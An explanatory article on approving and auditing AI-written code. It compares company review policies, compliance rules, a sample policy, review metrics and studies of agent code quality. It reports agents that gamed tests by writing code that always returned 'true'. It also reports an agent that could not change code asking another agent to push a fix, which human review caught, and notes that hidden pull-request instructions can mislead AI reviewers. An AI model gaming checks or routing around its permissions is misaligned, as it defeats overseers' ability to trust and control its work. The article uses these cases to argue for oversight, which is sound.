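| The submitter checks every change | Debian | "understand, review, test, and, where appropriate, modify AI-assisted output" |
| Review depends on risk | Clinton | "We tier our codebase by risk" |
| Human review is optional | Lopopolo | "Humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to" |
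| Human review is banned | McCarthy | "Code must not be reviewed by humans" |

Neither OWASP's text nor Debian's requires anyone other than the submitter to review a pull request. Newman and colleagues describe both as requiring human review of every pull request, which is true only if the submitter's own review counts. Debian also leaves disclosure of AI use voluntary, so its reviewers may not know whether a person or a model wrote a change.

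StrongDM replaced review with a different kind of testing. Its agents had cheated on ordinary tests, for example by writing code that always returned "true". The team now describes what users should be able to do in "scenarios", which it often stores outside the codebase, and a language model judges the results. The team's main measure is:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all observed runs

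It also built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour. But an average can hide a serious fault. If 970 of 1,000 runs succeed, satisfaction is 97%, whether the other 30 runs misplace a button or expose another customer's files. McCarthy gives no defect or incident rates, so outsiders can't judge how well the method works.

The OpenAI team started with three engineers, who directed agents to write about a million lines of code in five months. Agents review most changes and often merge their own. The team has few compulsory checks because it finds that it loses more time by waiting than by correcting mistakes. Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible if agents produced less code, and that nobody knows yet whether the design will stay coherent over several years. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they gave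 agents much of that work.

In a podcast from the software company Tessl, Lopopolo said that the team came to trust the quality of its agents' code when a third engineer joined and there were more pull requests than the team could review. That volume explains why the team no longer reviewed every pull request, but it isn't evidence that the code didn't need review.

### The argument for ending human review

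*The End of Code Review* makes the fullest case for ending mandatory human review. Its argument depends on the premises that human reviewers find few faults, machines can check more, and delay is harmful.

On the first premise, the paper argues that people mostly catch surface problems and rubber-stamp agents' code because checking it properly takes too much effort. For both claims it cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, which long predates coding agents and didn't measure how many defects reviewers missed. There is better recent evidence that review has become less thorough. For example, silent approvals tripled at the company that set out to double its output. But if reviewers are overloaded, giving them fewer changes to review might also solve the problem.

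The second premise is true of how much material a machine can check. An agent can read a change together with the full test suite, the history of each function and the documentation, at any hour. However, much of the paper's evidence comes from SWE-bench, where the best scores rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. That benchmark tests whether an agent can fix a problem someone has already described, not whether it can notice one unprompted, as a reviewer must. The paper also cites studies in which AI reviewers found the same kinds of defect as people, but they could still miss some defects that people would find.

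Current models are much stronger, so this premise will probably keep gaining support, but even they lack access to decisions that nobody wrote down. The paper proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a change merges, which helps only when the agents miss different faults.

The third premise concerns cost. Review takes up working time and can delay a change by a day or more. As AI reviewers improve, they leave fewer faults for people to find, while a person's time costs as much as before. The paper concludes that mandatory human review of routine changes already costs more than it saves, but doesn't calculate either amount. A team could estimate the saving like this:

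expected saving = chance that the AI reviewer misses a serious fault × chance that a person catches it × cost of the fault

Suppose a person catches half of the faults that the AI reviewer misses. For a routine change with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a missed fault that takes 20 hours to repair, human review saves an average of 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds. For a payment change with a 1 in 50 chance of a missed fault that takes 200 hours to repair, it saves two hours. An hour of review is worthwhile only for the payment change. If a better AI reviewer missed a quarter as many faults, the saving on the payment change would fall to half an hour, which is less time than the review takes.

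The argument is therefore strong for routine changes and gets stronger as AI reviewers improve, but it doesn't justify the same rule for all code. The paper keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, so its policy is closer to Anthropic's than to StrongDM's.

Teams can also reduce delay without removing the reviewer. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a Google team whose reviewers approve a change on the condition that its tests pass. This removes a 12-hour wait for a colleague in another time zone to confirm the results.

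### Accountability, shared understanding and security

Critics of StrongDM's policy ask who is responsible when code that nobody has read causes harm. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that existing regulation isn't prepared for this. *The End of Code Review* acknowledges the gap but argues that ethical questions belong in software planning and post-release monitoring.

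A company can hold someone responsible for a system without making that person read every line, as long as they have enough information to notice a problem and enough authority to stop a release. An approval from someone who hasn't read the code records who approved the change but doesn't make it any safer. Accountability is therefore a good reason to name an owner for every change, but a weaker reason to require line-by-line reading.

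A more direct reason for people to read code is to share an understanding of it. In *What's the Purpose of PRs in the Age of AI?*, Bennison (2026) argues that companies must either accept the review bottleneck so that employees know their codebases well, or rely on AI to understand code that AI wrote and reviewed. *The End of Code Review* argues, by contrast, that agents can explain a change whenever someone asks. It acknowledges that teams would lose informal conversations and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.

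Review may already be teaching people less. In Newman and colleagues' survey, half of those who answered a question on this said review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed. Bennison, who still wants to read the code, admits to adding less value as a reviewer than a year or two ago. A team that keeps human review for the sake of understanding should check that people are still learning from it.

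The security argument is about what agents are allowed to do as well as the mistakes they make. *The End of Code Review* concedes that no defence fully protects AI reviewers from instructions hidden in a pull request.

Agents can also get around a rule without an attacker. Anthropic has an agent that investigates production alerts but can't change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent that could write code to push a fix. The agents couldn't complete the change without human review, which caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that limits should apply to what an agent can access and do, including through other agents, rather than depend on its instructions.

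### What compliance rules require

Some organisations can't choose their approval policy freely, because laws, contracts or standards require separation of duties, meaning that no one person can both make and release a change.

| Rule | What it requires | Consequence for agents' code |
|---|---|---|
| Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Managers of listed companies assess their controls over financial reporting every year | The law doesn't mention code review, but auditors commonly check who can change software that affects the accounts |
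| PCI DSS version 4, for organisations that handle payment cards | A review of custom code before release, by people or tools. If people do it, the reviewer can't be the author, and management must approve | A tool may review the code, but an authorised party must still approve the change |
| Source level 4 of SLSA, a voluntary standard for protecting software from tampering | Two trusted people agree to each change to a protected branch | An agent can't be one of the two |
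| An appendix on AI-assisted coding in OWASP's AI security standard (*付録 C* in Japanese) | Autonomous agents can't approve, merge, sign or deploy what they generated | This clause alone doesn't rule out approval by a different agent |

Only SLSA's top level requires two people for every change to protected code. The submitter can be one of them, but if an agent submits a change by itself, two people have to review it.

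The word "author" in the card rules is ambiguous when an agent writes the code. If the agent is the author, the developer who gave it the task could count as an independent reviewer, although both may be working from the same wrong idea of what the code should do. A company should agree on its interpretation with its auditor before relying on it. Meta avoids part of the problem by not using RADAR on code covered by Sarbanes-Oxley.

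### Choices a policy has to make

For approval, it is safest to treat whoever gave the agent its task as the author, because that person may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task. A team should also use one definition of "author" when it reports review coverage, since the figures Agarwal and colleagues found depended heavily on who counted as the author.

Letting submitters approve their own low-risk changes saves time. CodeRabbit, which sponsored LeadDev's survey, releases most such changes without human review. It tracks the defects each engineer introduces. An engineer who releases risky changes without asking for a review loses the freedom to skip review until their record improves. This policy rewards good judgement, but it restricts engineers only after they have released risky code, and it may discourage them from reporting their own mistakes.

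Responsibility after a failure is also unclear. LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. But the requester may have had no say in the rules that let the change through. A fairer policy makes the submitter responsible for the change, a human approver responsible for their review, and a named manager responsible for whatever the automatic rules approve.

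Some code should always go to a person for review. CodeRabbit's Harjot Gill would send changes to payments, permissions, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area. OWASP adds files that run automatically when a team builds or releases its software, and the instruction files that coding agents read, such as `AGENTS.md`. One new line in an instruction file can affect everything an agent writes afterwards.

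Repository settings can enforce these choices. On GitHub, the `CODEOWNERS` file lists who is responsible for which files, and a team can require the owners' approval before a merge. The file should also list an owner for itself, so that an agent can't remove an owner without anyone noticing. Administrators should have to follow the same rules.

Agents also need their own accounts, without permission to approve changes. GitHub stops an account from approving its own pull request, but if an agent has access to a person's account, as at the fintech startup in *Who Approved This?*, GitHub can't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's.

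### Approval in practice

LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished. In the survey, 82% said developers still manually review all or most AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the wider system, and 47% said their organisation relied on coding agents to review code those agents had written.

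The sponsor sells AI review, and people with review problems may have been more likely to respond. Still, the responses suggest that requiring human review of every change often leads to less checking than the policy implies.

Approval rules introduced after an outage are harder to verify. In March 2026 Amazon denied a Financial Times report that it would require senior sign-off on some AI-assisted changes. It said none of the outages behind the report involved AI-written code, and only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal wiki.

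According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages, and someone had deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting. The deleted reference suggests that people at Amazon thought AI was a factor, but it doesn't show that the approval rule ever took effect.

In a better-supported report, NDTV cited a Business Insider story based on internal documents and said that Amazon required two reviews for changes to 335 critical retail systems during a 90-day "code safety reset". That rule applied to those systems whether or not AI was used, so Amazon's denial doesn't clearly contradict it.

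Amazon also confirmed that its cloud business introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after an incident involving its coding agent Kiro. Amazon blamed the incident on a misconfigured role. The rule governs access to live systems, not code review. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents' access.

Claude wrote about 80% of Anthropic's merged code when Clinton described the company's process. Several review agents, each with a narrow task, check every pull request and must write a proof of each fault they report. Some codebases always require human approval. In others, Claude can review and merge changes. The company logs the reasons for each of these approvals, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. A new AI reviewer only posts comments until it has proved reliable, and Anthropic's security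 team tests it by trying to get malicious changes past it.

The Claude Code team uses a similar division, according to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Its members review critical changes manually but increasingly rely on AI for the product's outer layers. Anthropic's advice to customers is more cautious than its own practice. In its training material, Anthropic tells them that AI findings don't approve or block a pull request on their own.

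The share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but more comments don't necessarily mean fewer faults. The company estimates that its current checks would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Clinton's claim that separate agents don't share biases and blind spots is probably too optimistic, since reviewers built on similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

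### A sample policy

The online shop could start with a policy like this:

| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| Whoever gives an agent a task is the author of its code and must be able to explain it. | The reviewer needs someone who can answer questions. |
| Someone other than the author approves changes to payments, login, customer data, databases, shared interfaces, release settings and agents' instructions. | Faults here can spread widely or be hard to undo, and the author may have misunderstood the task. |
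| The author may merge other changes once the tests and a separate AI reviewer pass them. | A second person would usually find too little to justify the delay. |
| No agent may approve changes, edit these rules or use a person's account. | Otherwise agents could complete a restricted change without a person. |
| Any new commit cancels earlier approvals. | The approver hasn't seen the new code. |
| During an outage, the engineer on call may merge an urgent fix alone, and a colleague reviews it the next working day. | Customers shouldn't have to wait for a reviewer, but a rushed fix can cause another fault. |
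| The author leads the repair after a failure. The head of engineering answers for changes that merged without a second person. | Authors control their own changes, but only the head of engineering can change the rules. |
| The same rules apply to code that people write by hand. | A wrong refund costs the shop the same either way, and nobody has a reason to hide their use of AI. |

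## Checking after merge whether review is working

The online shop could follow its policy exactly and still merge faulty code. To find out whether review works, a team has to look at what it merged and what happened to that code afterward. Several measures are easy to collect, but each can look good while review gets worse.

### What each measure can miss

| Measure | Sign of trouble | How it can mislead |
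|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | More changes merge with no human review | An approval counts even if nobody read the code |
| Substantive review | Fewer reviews contain a written comment | Better code needs fewer comments, and trivial comments count too |
| Review time per changed line | Reviewers approve large changes in minutes | A page left open looks like careful reading |
| Reverts | People undo more merged changes | They may repair a fault instead, or never notice it |
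| Follow-up fixes | More bug fixes soon after a merge | A fix may concern an older fault |
| Incidents | More failures reach customers | They are rare, and a gradual release can hide poor review |
| Code that no person has read | Its share of the codebase grows | A submitter may have read the code without leaving a record |

Teams usually measure review coverage by counting pull requests, which can hide how much code nobody reviews. Suppose people review 70 of 100 pull requests, averaging 40 lines each, and the other 30 average 200 lines. Coverage is 70%, but nobody has reviewed 6,000 of the 8,800 changed lines (68%). Houck notes that the engineers behind Meta's auto-approval system want companies to monitor whether people learn less about the code as automated review expands. A team could start by listing the parts of its codebase that nobody has written or reviewed by hand in the past year.

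To learn whether agents' changes fail more often, a team has to link each revert to the change it reverses. He et al. found that pull requests labelled as AI-written were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, meaning that they were less likely to undo earlier work. The figure doesn't show how often people later had to undo the AI-written pull requests themselves.

### How a target can reward weaker review

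Suppose a team merges 100 changes a week. Of these, 40 take 2 hours and 60 take 10 hours, so the median time to merge is 10 hours. A manager sets a target of 4 hours. If reviewers approve 15 of the slower changes within an hour, without reading them, the median drops to 2 hours, even though the other 85 changes take as long as before.

A target for the number of merged pull requests has the same weakness, and faults can even help a team meet it. A faulty change that needs two later fixes counts as three merged pull requests, but if a careful review had caught the faults before merge, there might have been only one.

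He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review coverage and depth as well as for output. This would make a decline in either visible, but people can meet such targets with silent approvals and trivial comments. These measures are therefore more useful for spotting problems than for rewarding people.

### What happened to agents' code after merge

Researchers have applied similar measures to open-source projects. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros et al., 2026) looks at how soon people changed agents' code, and *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller et al., 2025) studies projects that adopted Cursor. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026) tracks problems that code scanners can detect, while *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracks later bug fixes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed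 Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tests how much such results depend on the method.

| Study | Age of the tools | Sample and comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | June to August 2025 | 1,560 commits from each of five agents and 1,560 from people | People changed agents' lines slightly sooner |
| He, Miller and colleagues | Adopted January 2024 to March 2025 | 806 projects that adopted Cursor and 1,380 similar ones that didn't | 30% more scanner warnings, 42% more complexity, no clear change in duplication |
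| Liu and colleagues | Mostly mid-2025 to March 2026 | 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 projects, with no human comparison | 22.7% of the problems introduced were still there |
| Xia and Miller | May 2025 to May 2026 | Agents' and people's lines in the same 182 projects | Similar overall change, but a 49% higher rate of corrections |
| Rahman, Begoug and Shihab | Up to July 2025 | 1,470 agent-generated and 1,332 human pull requests in 215 projects | Code from Copilot and similar agents lasted longer, with no reliable difference for Devin |

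Later changes aren't necessarily a sign of bad code, since developers also rewrite good code to add features. Popescu and colleagues counted the commits whose added lines had all survived after three days, one week and three weeks. Large changes are less likely to meet this standard. If every line had an independent 99% chance of surviving, a 60-line change, roughly the median human pull request in the study, would stay intact 55% of the time. A 376-line change, roughly the median for Claude Code, would stay intact only 2% of the time. Size can't be the whole explanation for lower survival, because Codex's code also survived less often than people's, even though its pull requests were about as small. But the differences were small, and the researchers measured survival from the first commit rather than from the merge, so some of the changes may be corrections made during review.

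The Cursor result partly reflects volume, because more code brings more warnings and more total complexity. When He, Miller and colleagues accounted for the size and pace of each project, the increase in warnings disappeared, but complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, was still about 9% higher. The median project that adopted Cursor had three contributors, so many of these projects may have had little independent review even before adopting it.

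Liu and colleagues ran code scanners before and after each AI-written commit and found that 9.1% of commits introduced at least one problem. The commits added slightly fewer minor maintainability problems than they removed, but about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. It is unclear whether people would have done better, because the study had no human comparison. The researchers left one out because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, which makes purely human code hard to identify.

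In one example, Copilot replaced a number in Intel's librealsense software with a named constant it never defined. The faulty code stayed there for more than three weeks. A scanner can find a mistake like this in seconds, so the problems that survived review may reflect missing automated checks as much as careless reviewers.

Xia and Miller provide the strongest evidence of harm. They followed each line until another commit changed it, then classified the reason for the change. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. However, they found no significant difference in the overall rate of change, in reverts or in security fixes. The estimate for reverts was imprecise, and agents' lines could have been reverted at anywhere from about half to three and a half times the rate of people's.

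Classifying fixes is a weak point in this kind of research. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found that language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, while keyword rules did much worse. In the group's earlier work, a search for "auth", meant to find security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. When the group applied Xia and Miller's design to its own data, the result for corrections depended on the classifier. Xia and Miller's classifier agreed closely with a person on 100 commits, though, so their finding isn't simply a keyword error.

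The results also depend on whether the analysis treats lines as independent evidence. They aren't, because a single commit can change hundreds of them. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects suggested that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines from the same project being related, only 3 did, and comparisons within projects found no difference. The earlier study, *Will It Survive?* (2026), found that at any given time Copilot's lines were about 25% less likely to change than human lines in the same projects, and Codex's about 31% less likely. That may be because the code was good or because people avoided changing it.

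A count of smaller follow-up fixes can overstate the repair work left to people, because agents make some of the fixes themselves. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab describe a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues in which the odds of needing a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agent-generated pull requests as for human ones. If 10% of human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of agents' would. The agent that wrote the pull request also made 69.6% of the fixes, though someone still has to check them.

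The evidence on security is mixed. Xia and Miller's scanner found 1.14 times as many security problems per line in agents' code as in people's, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which covers December 2024 to July 2025, found that agents' code had 37% lower odds of containing a suspicious security pattern, mainly because it had fewer hard-coded passwords and keys and fewer commands that run text as code. The studies covered different projects and periods, and the first counted problems per line while the second checked whether a change contained any. Neither shows how many of the problems an attacker could exploit. *Not All Agents Are Equal* also found that people reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as human ones.

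Only Xia and Miller directly tested whether skipping review is associated with more work later. Across 177 projects, each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review was associated with about 6% more change to agent-written lines relative to human-written lines. This measure includes all changes, not just bug fixes. The association was barely statistically significant, and the six project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the differences between projects. Projects that skip review may also differ in other ways, such as how quickly they rewrite their code.

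None of these studies counted production incidents, and Meta's low incident rate for auto-approved changes is partly due to which changes it selected for auto-approval. Current agents are also more capable than those in the studies. A team therefore can't tell from published results whether its own reviewers are missing serious faults.

### Auditing merged changes

A more direct check is to pick merged changes at random and review them again, more carefully. The online shop could do this every quarter:

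1. List every change in the merge history, including those that software approved and those that nobody reviewed.
2. Divide the list into changes with a substantive review, silent approvals, auto-approved changes and changes with no approval. Pick some from each group at random.
3. Give each change to someone who knows that part of the code but didn't write or approve it. Hide the earlier comments and approvals.
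4. Agree in advance what counts as a serious fault, such as one that would have been reason enough to block the merge.
5. Have the auditor start from the original task, read the change and the code that depends on it, and try it out.
6. Ask a second person to confirm each serious fault, then work out why review missed it.

The last step determines what to change. If a reviewer had only five minutes for a payment change, the team should correct that change's risk tier. If the fault was in an auto-approved change, the team should pause auto-approval for that kind of change.

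When a team audits some groups of changes more heavily than others, it has to weight each group's fault rate by that group's share of merges to estimate the overall rate. Suppose people approved 900 changes and software approved 100, and the team audits 75 from each group. It finds serious faults in 3 of the human-approved changes (4%) and 9 of the auto-approved ones (12%). The estimated overall rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12%, or 4.8%. Dividing the 12 faulty changes by the 150 audited would give 8%, which is too high because auto-approved changes make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the merges.

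Audits take time away from other reviews. A team that merges 60 changes a week merges 780 in 13 weeks. Auditing 150 of them for half an hour each takes 75 hours, or almost six hours a week. If the team has 20 reviewer hours a week, the audit uses more than a quarter of them, so the team may prefer to spread it over a year.

### What a clean audit can rule out

Suppose the auditors pick 150 changes at random from all merges and find no serious faults. The true rate could still be about 2%. If 2% of changes had a serious fault, each one picked would have a 98% chance of being sound, and the chance that all 150 were sound would be 0.98^150, or about 5%. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that solves this equation:

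(1 − fault rate)^number of changes audited = 0.05

For 150 changes, the answer is 1.98%. Dividing 3 by the number of changes gives nearly the same result.

| Changes audited with no serious fault found | Highest plausible fault rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

At 60 merges a week, a 2% rate would mean about 62 serious faults a year. If only 40 of the 150 changes were auto-approved, the rate for auto-approved changes could still be about 7%, even with no faults found among those 40.

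These limits apply only to faults the auditors can recognise. If auditors notice half of all serious faults, the true rate could still be nearly 4% after a clean audit of 150 changes. The team can estimate the share they notice by planting faults in some of the changes. But auditors may all miss the same kind of fault, for example because nobody knows that an old part of the system depends on the changed code. Auditing more changes won't reveal this kind of fault. When an incident or customer complaint reveals one, the team should add it to what auditors look for and recheck similar merged changes.
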